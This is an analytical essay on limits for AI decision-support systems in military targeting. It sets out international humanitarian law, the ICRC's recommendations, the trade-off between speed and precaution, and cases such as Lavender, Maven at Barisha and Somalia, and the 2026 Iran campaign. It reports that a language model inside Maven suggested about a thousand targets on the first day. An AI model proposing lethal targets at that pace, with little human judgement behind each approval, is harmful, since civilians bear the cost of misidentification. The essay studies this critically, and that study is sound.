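# Limits on AI decision-support in armed conflict: defined tasks, independent checks and time for human judgement

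## What AI decision-support does in war, and what the law asks of its users

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that combines data sources and gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a human decision-maker. In armed conflict, the data may be satellite images, drone video, social media posts or mobile phone signals. The decision may be where to send fuel, whom to detain or what to bomb. Lawyers, armed forces and humanitarian organisations disagree about what limits such software needs when it supports decisions to use force. Most of the proposed limits are meant to ensure that the person who formally decides has actually judged the case.

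Militaries have used computerised decision support since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). The early systems ran on decision trees that specialists wrote and extended by hand. Machine-learning systems instead extract patterns from large amounts of data during training, and users often cannot inspect those patterns. The best-known current example is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that the US military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets with the help of AI. Media reports cited in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe Maven as a key enabler of the fast, sustained targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran.

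In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish three functions of decision-support software. Descriptive software filters and flags information, predictive software forecasts events such as enemy movements, and prescriptive software nominates a target or ranks courses of action. One system may do all three. Descriptions are easier to check than forecasts, because an analyst can compare a description with a new photograph but has nothing to compare with a forecast of someone's actions until the moment has passed.

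### Where decision support ends and autonomous weapons begin

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its user sends it into an area for some period. Its sensors and a stored target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle, then determine what it strikes and when. It need not contain AI; Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications include landmines.

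An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian car for an armoured vehicle attacks the car unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by an AI-DSS leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Proposals to limit autonomous weapons therefore concentrate on the weapon's range, duration and permitted targets, and on ways to switch it off. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun argue that limits should protect the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard what the software presents. An AI-DSS can also shape a force's work long before and after an attack, while an autonomous weapon operates only during one.

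The boundary between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon can depend on a setting. The US Patriot missile system detects and selects targets in both its manual and auto-fire modes, using the same hardware. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target; in auto-fire mode, the system engages it on its own. If an operator approves every recommendation within seconds, a decision-support system works much like one in auto-fire mode, even if its setting has not changed.

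### One target, from data to strike

Military doctrines divide the targeting process differently. The United States and NATO each use a cycle of six phases, while Blanchard and Bruun condense several doctrines into four: setting goals, developing targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. The phases overlap and loop back on each other. Suppose, for example, that a force wants to stop rocket fire from around a town, and its software flags a warehouse on the outskirts.

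It starts with data collection. Satellites and drones photograph the area, receivers pick up radio and phone traffic, and people file reports, producing more material than any staff could read. An AI-DSS merges this data, and an image classifier scores the objects in the pictures. Detection happens when a score crosses a threshold. Here, the software flags the warehouse because lorries that resemble rocket transporters have stopped there on four nights.

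The next step is nomination, in which an analyst or the software itself proposes the warehouse as a target and gives it a priority. According to Blanchard and Bruun, armed forces reportedly already use AI-DSS for this. Even when a human reviews every entry, the ranking influences what the reviewer sees and dwells on. When the proposed target is a person, the nomination may rest on correlation, with the system flagging someone because data about their daily movements resemble the data on suspected fighters.

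The most detailed public description of such a system comes from *+972 Magazine*, which reported in April 2024 on an Israeli system named Lavender. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) summarises the report. According to that report, Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed everyone above a set threshold as an operative of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and a human operator then checked only whether the person was male. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, gives a different account of Israeli procedure, in which AI serves only the early gathering of intelligence and later stages include corroboration and a review by legal advisers. Public evidence does not settle which account fits which strikes. In both accounts software proposed targets, and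 they differ mainly on how much work people did between the proposal and the strike.

Much of that work is target vetting, which means checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target. For the warehouse, analysts would ask whether the coordinates are right, how old the images are, what else could explain the lorries, and whether any record shows another use of the building. US doctrine separates vetting from validation, which checks whether a target fits the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement. A target can pass one and fail the other. For example, the intelligence on a hospital may be accurate, but the law generally prohibits attacking it.

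In the legal and collateral-damage assessment that follows, staff estimate what the attack would do to people and buildings nearby, and a legal adviser tells the commander whether the law permits the attack. Some states already compute the civilian casualty estimate that informs this advice. AI might improve the estimate by mapping critical infrastructure, such as a water main that runs behind the warehouse and supplies half the town.

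The next step is choosing the weapon, which the military calls "weaponeering". This means deciding which munition and fuse to use, and the direction and hour of the attack. There is software for this step too. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that has advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on material including military doctrine and IHL, to help choose the munition for a given target.

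The file now goes to a commander, who can approve the strike, refuse it or send the file back. After approval, an AI-DSS can keep track of the target's location. *+972 Magazine* reported that a second Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a listed person had reached home, and that the attack then followed. After the strike, staff assess the damage, in some cases with AI tools, and their findings inform the next round of targeting. If they record only whether the building collapsed, they will not find out whether it was the right building.

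By the time the commander reads the file, several systems may have contributed to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to protect and assist people affected by armed conflict, describes such a chain in its 2024 report on the challenges facing IHL. One system classifies targets in drone footage, a second uses the result to recommend a weapon, and a third forecasts how the adversary will respond. An error in the first can cascade through the others. Suppose that the lorries at the warehouse were bringing food and mattresses, and that displaced families sleep inside. The casualty estimate assumes that the warehouse is a rocket store, so it shows almost no civilians there at night. The planners choose two in the morning to spare the day workers. Although each step after the first error has worked as intended, the strike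 is set for an hour when the families are asleep inside.

The time available to catch such an error depends on the type of targeting. Deliberate targeting is planned attack on known targets, usually prepared a day or more ahead, so analysts can request new images or a second opinion. Dynamic targeting is attack on targets that appear or are identified too late for the planned cycle. A typical case is a rocket launcher that has just fired and is about to drive away. Staff face the same questions as in deliberate targeting, but they may have only minutes to answer them, and one person may have to handle several. In deliberate targeting, a building's use can change while it is on the target list, so a recent check is as important as a thorough one.

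### The rules that apply to an attack

IHL governs what people do with decision-support software, but it does not mention AI or prohibit the software itself. The most relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and most of them apply to "attacks". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study that tests language models against targeting law, explains that the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, so its rules bind them only to the extent that those rules are also customary law, the unwritten law that arises from the consistent practice of states.

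The rule of distinction allows attacks only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Those circumstances can change, which is a problem for any system that works from stored data, because a label that was correct when recorded can be wrong hours later. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian taxi that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while that use lasts. People change status too. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and nobody may attack a fighter who is surrendering or disabled by wounds. In case of doubt, the attacker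 must treat a person as a civilian.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no ratio or number for this. A commander has to weigh unlike things against each other, and lawyers ask afterwards whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have reached the same view. Software can estimate that a strike on a warehouse would kill four bystanders, but that estimate doesn't settle whether four deaths would be excessive for the advantage of destroying that warehouse that week.

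Article 57 of the Protocol, on precautions, requires constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects. This duty applies to military operations generally, not only to attacks. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and is not specially protected. They must also choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably also customary law, both in wars between states and in civil wars.

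How much checking the law requires depends largely on what is "feasible". States generally read this as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account military and humanitarian considerations. The duty therefore depends on the time and means available. A platoon under fire is required to check less than a headquarters that has had a warehouse on its target list for three days. The ICRC concludes that relying on a single AI system's output is unlikely to satisfy the law, especially in pre-planned attacks, where there is time to consult other sources.

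Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets applies at several stages before the final check ahead of a strike. The attacker first decides which class of people it may lawfully target, such as all active members of an armed group. It then chooses a method for sorting individuals into that class (soldiers who meet them, analysts with files, or an AI-DSS) and the features the method will use. After that, it classifies particular individuals, finds them and confirms their identities. Any of these stages can put civilians on the target list. If the *+972 Magazine* account of Lavender is right, changing the rating threshold would have changed the classification of a great many people at once, without an operator looking at any of them. Wolf's reading of Article 57 is persuasive, because the duty falls on those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them. On this reading, a careful reviewer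 at the end of the process cannot discharge the duty alone.

### Why the ICRC wants people to make the determinations

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that a computer's output can inform their judgement but must not replace it. It takes the same view of detention, where the authorities have to consider a prisoner's age, health and individual circumstances. But the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, accepts that careful use of an AI-DSS may speed up the analysis of information and reduce the danger to civilians.

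Part of the reasoning is legal. IHL binds the parties to a conflict and ultimately the people who act for them. Software cannot comply with a treaty or stand trial for breaching one. In its discussion of autonomous weapons, the ICRC objects to comparing a human "decision" with a machine "decision". It argues that the proper comparison is between commanders who attack with different kinds of tool. This seems right, and it establishes who is accountable for the strike, but Blanchard and Bruun list how far that person may rely on the tool among the open legal questions.

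AI performs best with a well-defined goal, plentiful data and a finite set of outcomes, so the ICRC considers it better suited to planning transport or choosing among available weapons, and ill-suited to working out the purpose behind a person's action or whether the enemy intends to make military use of a hotel. War also makes data less reliable, because adversaries deceive each other and change their habits, and a model trained before the fighting may reflect a situation that no longer exists. Some of these limits are those of present technology, and better models could reduce them, most obviously in recognising objects in images. Technical progress will not provide a numerical value for "excessive", however, because the law does not contain one.

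There is also an ethical argument for human judgement. People, unlike machines, have moral agency, and a person may choose not to fire even when the law would allow it. The ICRC makes this argument mainly against autonomous weapons that target people, but its 2025 submission also cites ethical concerns as a reason to preserve human judgement in decision support.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) notes that some people insist on human control so that responsibility for a bad outcome can always be traced to a person, while others think that only humans can apply rules written for human executors. The two groups could accept quite different arrangements. A named officer's signature on the strike order would largely satisfy the first group, but it would not satisfy the second unless the officer had looked at the case.

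Most of the worry about AI-DSS concerns that gap between a signature and a judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information calls it into question. The ICRC considers it especially pronounced under pressure, and experimenters have tried to measure it. Rubber-stamping means approving an AI output without assessing the case it concerns, and it can happen without automation bias. An officer who distrusts the software may still approve its proposals without assessing them, because forty more are waiting or because a superior expects it, and training against automation bias would not help that officer much.

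### Where the proposed constraints come from

Many of the constraints now under discussion took shape in a short series of documents from the ICRC and its partners. In 2024 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, a research institute, published the results of an expert consultation on AI in decisions to use force. The ICRC also published a technical study it had commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. That August, Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, drew on both in an article, *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*. They suggested, fairly tentatively, that armed forces might limit an AI-DSS to clearly defined tasks or contexts, let users cross-check it against data from another source, give them time to engage critically with its outputs, and rule out some uses. The ICRC's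 2024 report on IHL took up several of the same ideas and linked the point about time to tactical patience, an old military practice of deliberately slowing down at chosen points to observe, check and deliberate before using force.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI. The ICRC replied on 11 April 2025 with the submission already mentioned, whose annex is the fullest version of the list. The annex contains sixteen recommendations, which the ICRC calls preliminary and non-exhaustive. The first is a guiding principle, to preserve human control and judgement. Seven concern design, development and review, and eight concern use. Some address developers, others states or the commanders and staff who work with the systems, and the wording varies between "must" and "should". Parts of the annex restate duties that IHL already imposes,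 but the annex itself is not a treaty.

Armed forces should use an AI decision-support system only for tasks and in contexts for which it has passed rigorous testing and review, and should exclude it from some uses entirely. Users must assess information from all sources reasonably available and cross-check the system's outputs against it. Planners should consider slowing the process at certain points to leave time for deliberation. Interfaces should let users challenge an output, and users should be trained to recognise the system's limits and their own tendency to defer to it. States must conduct legal reviews of many of these systems, and findings from after-action reviews should inform a process that can suspend a system until its faults are fixed.

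## Why armed forces want speed, and whether it reduces harm

Armed forces buy AI decision-support largely to go faster, and most of these constraints slow them down. How much the constraints conflict with that aim depends on which kind of speed a force wants.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time from detecting a target to acting on it, and throughput is the number of targets a force processes in a given period. A force needs low latency when a target will soon move. If a rocket launcher drives off within ten minutes of firing, and identification, legal advice and approval together take twelve, the launcher gets away, however many other targets the headquarters handles that day.

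Striking a thousand fixed sites, such as radar stations, bunkers and barracks, requires high throughput rather than fast work on each one. Because the sites stay where they are, a staff could spend three weeks on each file and still strike all thousand on the same day, provided enough people worked in parallel.

A force that pauses to double-check a mobile launcher may lose the chance to strike it, whereas double-checking a barracks takes analysts some hours and perhaps delays the strike by a day. But if the force processes more targets without adding reviewers, each reviewer has less time per target and may check the barracks as hurriedly as the launcher. That hurry would come from the force's own plans, since the barracks isn't moving.

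### The military case for speed

The most obvious reason armed forces want speed is that a target may move before they can strike it. A launcher that escapes can fire again, perhaps at a town, and software can greatly shorten the search for it. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about the US programme behind the Maven Smart System, describes a US cell that passed the locations of Russian forces to Ukraine in 2022 in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). At times only seconds passed between an American detection and the Ukrainian response.

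People may have no time to deliberate when a missile is incoming. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) treats automated air defences as the closest precedent for AI in targeting. They operate only in a narrow range of situations and on parameters that people set in advance. The case for speed is hard to dispute here, because holding fire lets the missile strike, and the people it hits may be civilians. But two ICRC advisers, Stewart and Hinds (2023), recall in *Algorithms of war* that US Patriot batteries twice fired on coalition aircraft in 2003 after the system misclassified them as missiles. Investigators faulted training that had taught operators to trust the software. The argument from self-defence is also much weaker for an attack on a weapons factory, which poses no immediate threat.

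Commanders also worry about an enemy who decides faster. The Pentagon launched Project Maven, the forerunner of today's platform, in 2017 because it feared a war with China. Manson tells Bateman that Bob Work, then deputy defence secretary, wanted automation that would let US forces get ahead of an adversary's thinking. If one side needs a day to act on what it sees and the other needs an hour, the slower side keeps bombing positions that the faster one has left. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, expects a war with China to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. A state facing such a war would endanger its troops and the people they defend if it alone slowed down.

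Staff time is scarce in any war. Manson found that in one case from Maven's early days, five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot of what it showed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems when planning a strike (quoted in Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven merges these systems, so a commander can select a target and then a strike package by clicking on one screen. The same staff can process more targets, or a smaller staff can process the same number, but the work of reviewing each target does not shrink in proportion.

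Supporters add that saving time on routine work gives analysts more time for difficult questions. Palantir has built a tool that searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, using the US no-strike list and any other data the user selects. Its engineers also want to use aid workers' reports, photographs and social media posts, which are so numerous that analysts struggle to use them by hand within a fast targeting cycle. An analyst who gets the results in seconds could spend the time saved examining any building whose status is still in doubt.

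How much time software can save depends on what causes the delay. Deptula recalls that in 2015 planners could wait over 45 days for approval to strike a target in Syria, a delay he blames on policy. For some targets, US rules required complete certainty that a strike would cause no collateral damage. Faster analysis might provide that certainty sooner, but it cannot relax the rule. Deptula also thinks that tools for checking on civilians have little place in a war with China, the war he believes most needs throughput, because he expects the targets to be infrastructure and deeply buried command posts. By contrast, a US defence official, speaking anonymously to Air & Space Forces Magazine, thought that relying on speed would put civilians at much higher risk and that Chinese jamming could send weapons astray.

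### Target numbers in the Iran war

The 2026 US campaign against Iran shows how quickly an AI-assisted staff can now work through targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of over 3,000 targets hit in the first days. Manson reports 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and about 6,000 in ten days. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

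Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, credited AI tools with helping leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". According to Klare, the system can go through damage reports after a strike and draw up new target lists within minutes. US officers value this because it gives Iran no time to rebuild.

A staff and its software produced the totals together, and the totals don't show how much of the work the software did. No public record matches the 1,000 suggestions to the 1,000 strikes on the first day. Manson explains that the language model sped up the steps that lead to a decision, rather than finding targets in imagery.

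The totals also don't separate latency (how long each target took to process) from throughput (how many were processed in a given time). Manson points out that many of the targets were probably moving. Others were fixed sites that planners could have checked in the preceding weeks, since the United States chose the opening date. A primary school in Minab was among the buildings hit on that first day.

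A high count is also a doubtful measure of success. Jon Bateman, Manson's host, who once worked in the Pentagon, warns that it has been misled by numbers before, when it treated body counts as progress towards victory. Summers argues that even a single lawful strike can split a coalition or lose the cooperation of a community that was supplying intelligence, and that this loss may outweigh what the strike gained.

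### Whether the saved time protects civilians

Stewart and Hinds share the ICRC's view that an AI-DSS can help reduce the danger to civilians, but they doubt that speed itself helps. They argue that a faster tempo often increases that danger, which is why armed forces use tactical patience. One reply is that if software finishes the early steps in minutes, the commander can wait longer before the last one. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies targeting, because people need time at every stage.

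Some kinds of observation cannot be sped up. Before an attack, analysts may study the "pattern of life" around a target, meaning who is present, what schedules they keep and how they move about, and observing a week of activity takes a week. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians. The head of Central Command later said his forces had not had time to develop a pattern of life. Stewart and Hinds argue that searching older footage of the city would not have made up for this, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people behaved.

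They also argue that staff officers come to understand an area and its people by weighing possible courses of action, and may not gain that understanding if software gives them a finished plan.

Waiting can also make other options available. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, a US pilot who later became a general, was escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that bombing the buildings would have complied with the law and the rules of engagement. He and his wingman held back because they feared for the people nearby, and fifteen minutes later a gunship arrived and destroyed the firing positions. They could wait because the enemy's fire was doing little damage.

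Stewart and Hinds are most convincing on the pattern of life. Their point about planning is weaker where the work is clerical, because an officer learns little about a neighbourhood by moving between eight or nine computer systems. A force that automates this work could in principle spend the saved hours on observation, but that is up to the force. In Gaza, the Israeli military used AI tools to generate new targets and keep up the pace of its strikes after it had exhausted the list it compiled before the war, according to a *Washington Post* investigation. The military says that human analysts make the final call and comply with the law. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key staff devoted to protecting civilians and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Neither force appears to have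 put the time it saved into more checking.

### Misidentification in Afghanistan

Some of the best evidence on how civilians are harmed predates AI targeting. CNA (2018), a US non-profit research organisation, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. After a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. A helicopter crew targeted a convoy carrying women and children, believing it was preventing an attack.

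*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents for the same proportion, one half. Those incidents come from 20 years of military operations, according to CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, but the figure of one half is for Afghanistan alone.

These were human errors, so they support the case for software that recognises people and objects better than a tired soldier does. They support the case for speed much less, because a quicker approval would not have given the helicopter crew a better view of the convoy. Precise weapons don't solve the problem either, since a precision-guided munition does nothing to spare civilians whom the attacker has misidentified as the target, as Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*.

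Lewis and Ilachinski, of CNA, propose AI tools for this problem. One would alert a crew when more people appear around the target. Another would compare the latest image with the one behind the casualty estimate and flag changes such as extra vehicles beside a building. A third would detect that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one analysts had been tracking, and a fourth would recognise a red cross or red crescent. They analyse a drone strike in Kabul and conclude that such tools could possibly have helped to avert it. Their proposal is compatible with Stewart and Hinds's argument, because each alert prompts a crew to stop and look again, and it can save someone only if the crew has time to do so. In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski saw no sign that militaries were seeking to field equipment because it would protect civilians.

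The record of US special operations also offers some evidence on whether such pauses make missions less successful. Crootof reports that the rate of successful missions rose as the rate of civilian harm fell. One explanation is that a strike on the wrong person wastes effort that could have gone into finding the right one. But better intelligence would improve both rates, so the correlation doesn't prove that taking more care made the missions more successful.

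A similar pattern appears in the wider coalition campaign. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reforms to leadership, training and the use of data meant that by 2012 the coalition was causing 69 per cent fewer civilian deaths. If the restraint had endangered soldiers, more should have died in firefights, when troops are most likely to call for air strikes, but the available evidence suggests that this did not happen. These findings are evidence against the belief that every precaution reduces military effectiveness. However, the coalition had few targets a day and faced no rival air force, and Deptula would object that its experience is a poor guide to a war with China.

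### The Barisha strike and Maven's arrival in Somalia

AI can also add to the decisions people have to make in a hurry. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording organisation Airwars, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed on a road 300 metres away, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopters hit the vehicle, which was carrying three farm labourers home from work at an olive press. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and the third man, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

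Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. Better detection thus gave the commander another decision to make during the raid, with no extra time to make it. The attack also depended on a judgement about who was in the vehicle and what they intended, and on Barakat's account that judgement was wrong. The same detection might have saved American soldiers if the men had been fighters on their way to the compound, but without it the labourers might have driven past unnoticed.

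Shabibi also looks for Maven's effect across a whole campaign. According to Manson's book, US forces introduced its image-recognition models at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the country to compare the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, and the last row of the table is derived from the first two.

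| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, because 153 strikes at the earlier rate of deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 or so. The same arithmetic applies to any claim that AI spares civilians by making strikes more accurate. To keep the toll at 25 while launching 153 strikes, US forces would have had to cut deaths per strike by almost 60 per cent.

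The comparison cannot isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required US forces to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the toll of each, with or without AI.

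The numbers are also small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, so a rise from there to a little over one in five could be chance. The death counts are minimums that rest largely on local reports, and for the whole campaign since 2007 Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 deaths. Much of the information on strikes before 2019 came originally from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so the people gathering the data may have changed partway through the second period.

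In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version published by *The Intercept*, Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading, but the data could hardly have shown a reduction in harm, because looser rules would have hidden it. The technology was also at an early stage. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures are no guide to Maven in 2026, and they may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Palantir, which took over after Google left the project in 2018, told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

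A better test would compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same period. Outsiders can't do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. In February 2024, however, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped identify the targets of US strikes that month. Airwars describes this as the first such public declaration about individual strikes. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* also quotes Moore as saying that her command had recently had "more opportunities to target". Up to three civilians reportedly died in the strikes. The US military first judged two civilian deaths "more likely than not", and a later review acknowledged one casualty.

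## Restricting use to tested tasks and conditions, and ruling some uses out

A force can decide which outputs of an AI-DSS its officers should receive before it decides how long they should spend on each one. The ICRC recommends that armed forces use these systems only for tasks and in contexts for which they have rigorously tested and reviewed them. It wants AI kept out of a few uses entirely, however good the test results are.

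### From a proposed tool to a permitted use

The first step in the procedure is to decide whether to use such a tool at all. Suppose a brigade wants software that finds rocket launchers in drone video. A second analyst or a better camera might do the job, in which case there is no software to test. If the brigade still wants software, it has to state the task and its goal. "Find wheeled rocket launchers" is precise enough, but "find threats" is too vague, because two analysts watching the same video could disagree about what counts as a threat, and testers would have no agreed answers to check the software against.

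The ICRC wants a system's data to represent the place where the force will use it, including the civilians there, their buildings and how they move about. A detector trained only on launchers in empty desert may well mistake a cement mixer for a launcher. Good data can be hard to get. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book about Maven, training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. When the Maven team tried to build a submarine detector, it found that the navy's patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission.

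Testing should then simulate likely battlefield conditions, including enemy deception and civilians reacting to events around them. For the launcher detector, that means inflatable decoys, launchers under netting, fire engines and lorries loaded with pipes. The ICRC also wants developers to test how people use the system, so some trials need tired operators working under time pressure. It asks for particularly stringent standards of reliability but sets no pass mark. A sensible mark depends on what follows an alert. A false alert wastes some attention if an analyst only looks at the video again, but it could lead to deaths if it triggers a strike request.

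Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC counts software built into a weapon as part of the "means" of warfare, and software that influences how a force uses its weapons as part of the "method". On this reading, the launcher detector needs a legal review even though it cannot fire anything. The reviewers would have to consider its technical features and its operators' likely automation bias, and they might approve it for farmland but not for towns. The ICRC recommends that states at least consider such reviews, as good practice, for other AI-DSS involved in decisions to use force or detain people.

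The category of "method" is hard to delimit, because a paper map also influences where shells land and nobody reviews maps. A state could reasonably draw the line at software that selects, ranks or scores, since such software, unlike a map, can determine which buildings an officer looks at.

After these steps the force permits the use it has tested, and only that use.

### Describing, predicting and prescribing

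A launcher detector describes what is in a picture. Zhou and Greipl call for particular caution when software goes further and predicts something, such as the risk a person poses, or prescribes a course of action.

A threat score is harder to check than a detection, and it can be far less reliable than its accuracy rate suggests. In a town of 10,000 adults, 100 of them fighters, software that classifies 90 per cent of fighters and 90 per cent of civilians correctly would flag 90 fighters and 990 civilians. Eleven of every twelve people on its list would be civilians. False alerts can likewise outnumber real launchers in drone video, because launchers are also rare, but an analyst can dismiss many of those alerts at a glance.

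Another problem with predictions is that a model that scores people has to be trained on past cases that somebody labelled as fighters or civilians. If an army had recorded every man it killed as a fighter, the model would apply that assumption to the living. Zhou and Greipl warn that the training data may cast doubt on whether a force can lawfully rely on such a prediction, and that AI cannot repair a targeting policy that already breaks the law. AI would only apply the policy faster and more widely. Even an accurate forecast of what someone will do may not settle their legal status, because a civilian who will probably take up arms next month is still a civilian today.

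A recommendation to attack combines descriptions and predictions with a judgement about what matters most. An officer who wants to dispute it has to separate these, usually without seeing the options the software ranked lower or left out. The Pentagon is moving towards using software this way. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on a tool built from software agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

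The three grades are only a rough guide. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven can rank the aircraft available for a strike by time to target, distance and fuel. That ranking is a prescription, but its goal is clear and staff can check the arithmetic. Calling a building a barracks is only a description, yet it can get the people inside killed. Caution should depend on how easily staff can check an output and how much harm a mistake would do.

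Confining software to description also does not stop people from drawing bad conclusions from it. In the strike on the farm labourers at Barisha that Shabibi investigated, a rule limiting Maven to detecting vehicles would have permitted everything the software did.

### Why software cannot settle proportionality

Testing an AI system requires correct answers to compare its outputs with. Someone can usually establish whether an object is a launcher, but there is no record of correct answers about whether civilian harm would be excessive, so assessing proportionality is a poor candidate for a permitted use.

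To automate the judgement, a programmer would have to write a rule such as "forbid the attack if H > k × A", where H is the expected civilian harm, A is the expected military advantage, and k is the rate at which one may be traded for the other, which the law does not specify. H includes deaths, injuries and damage to property, so the programmer would need to decide how many broken legs equal a death and how to count a ruined water main. A depends on the commander's plan. For example, destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal the night before an enemy column needs it but almost nothing the night after.

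Instead of using the formula, a developer could train a model on past decisions by experienced commanders, and it might predict quite well what such commanders would approve. But the model would treat their approvals as correct, including any that were unlawful, and it would have little basis for predictions in cases unlike the earlier ones. Commanders are also inconsistent. A formula would at least treat like cases alike, though it would do so by applying a value of k that the officer using the software may never have seen.

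For some years US forces attached a number to this judgement, the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than this, the commander had to ask a superior for approval. Some values were zero, and the figure was reportedly thirty for operations in the Iraq war. The values determined who approved a strike and did not define what was lawful. Critics objected that officers would come to see any toll below the cut-off as acceptable. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine. A number calculated for each target might have a stronger effect on officers, because it would look as if someone had worked it out for that case.

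Software can still help to estimate H, because testers can compare its estimates with what surveys find.

### How accuracy changes with place and weather

A test result applies to the conditions in which the system was tested. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts of the army's 18th Airborne Corps. In adverse conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Computer vision has improved considerably since then, so these figures are out of date, but the size of the drop still shows that a single average is a poor guide for a commander whose conditions differ from those of the test.

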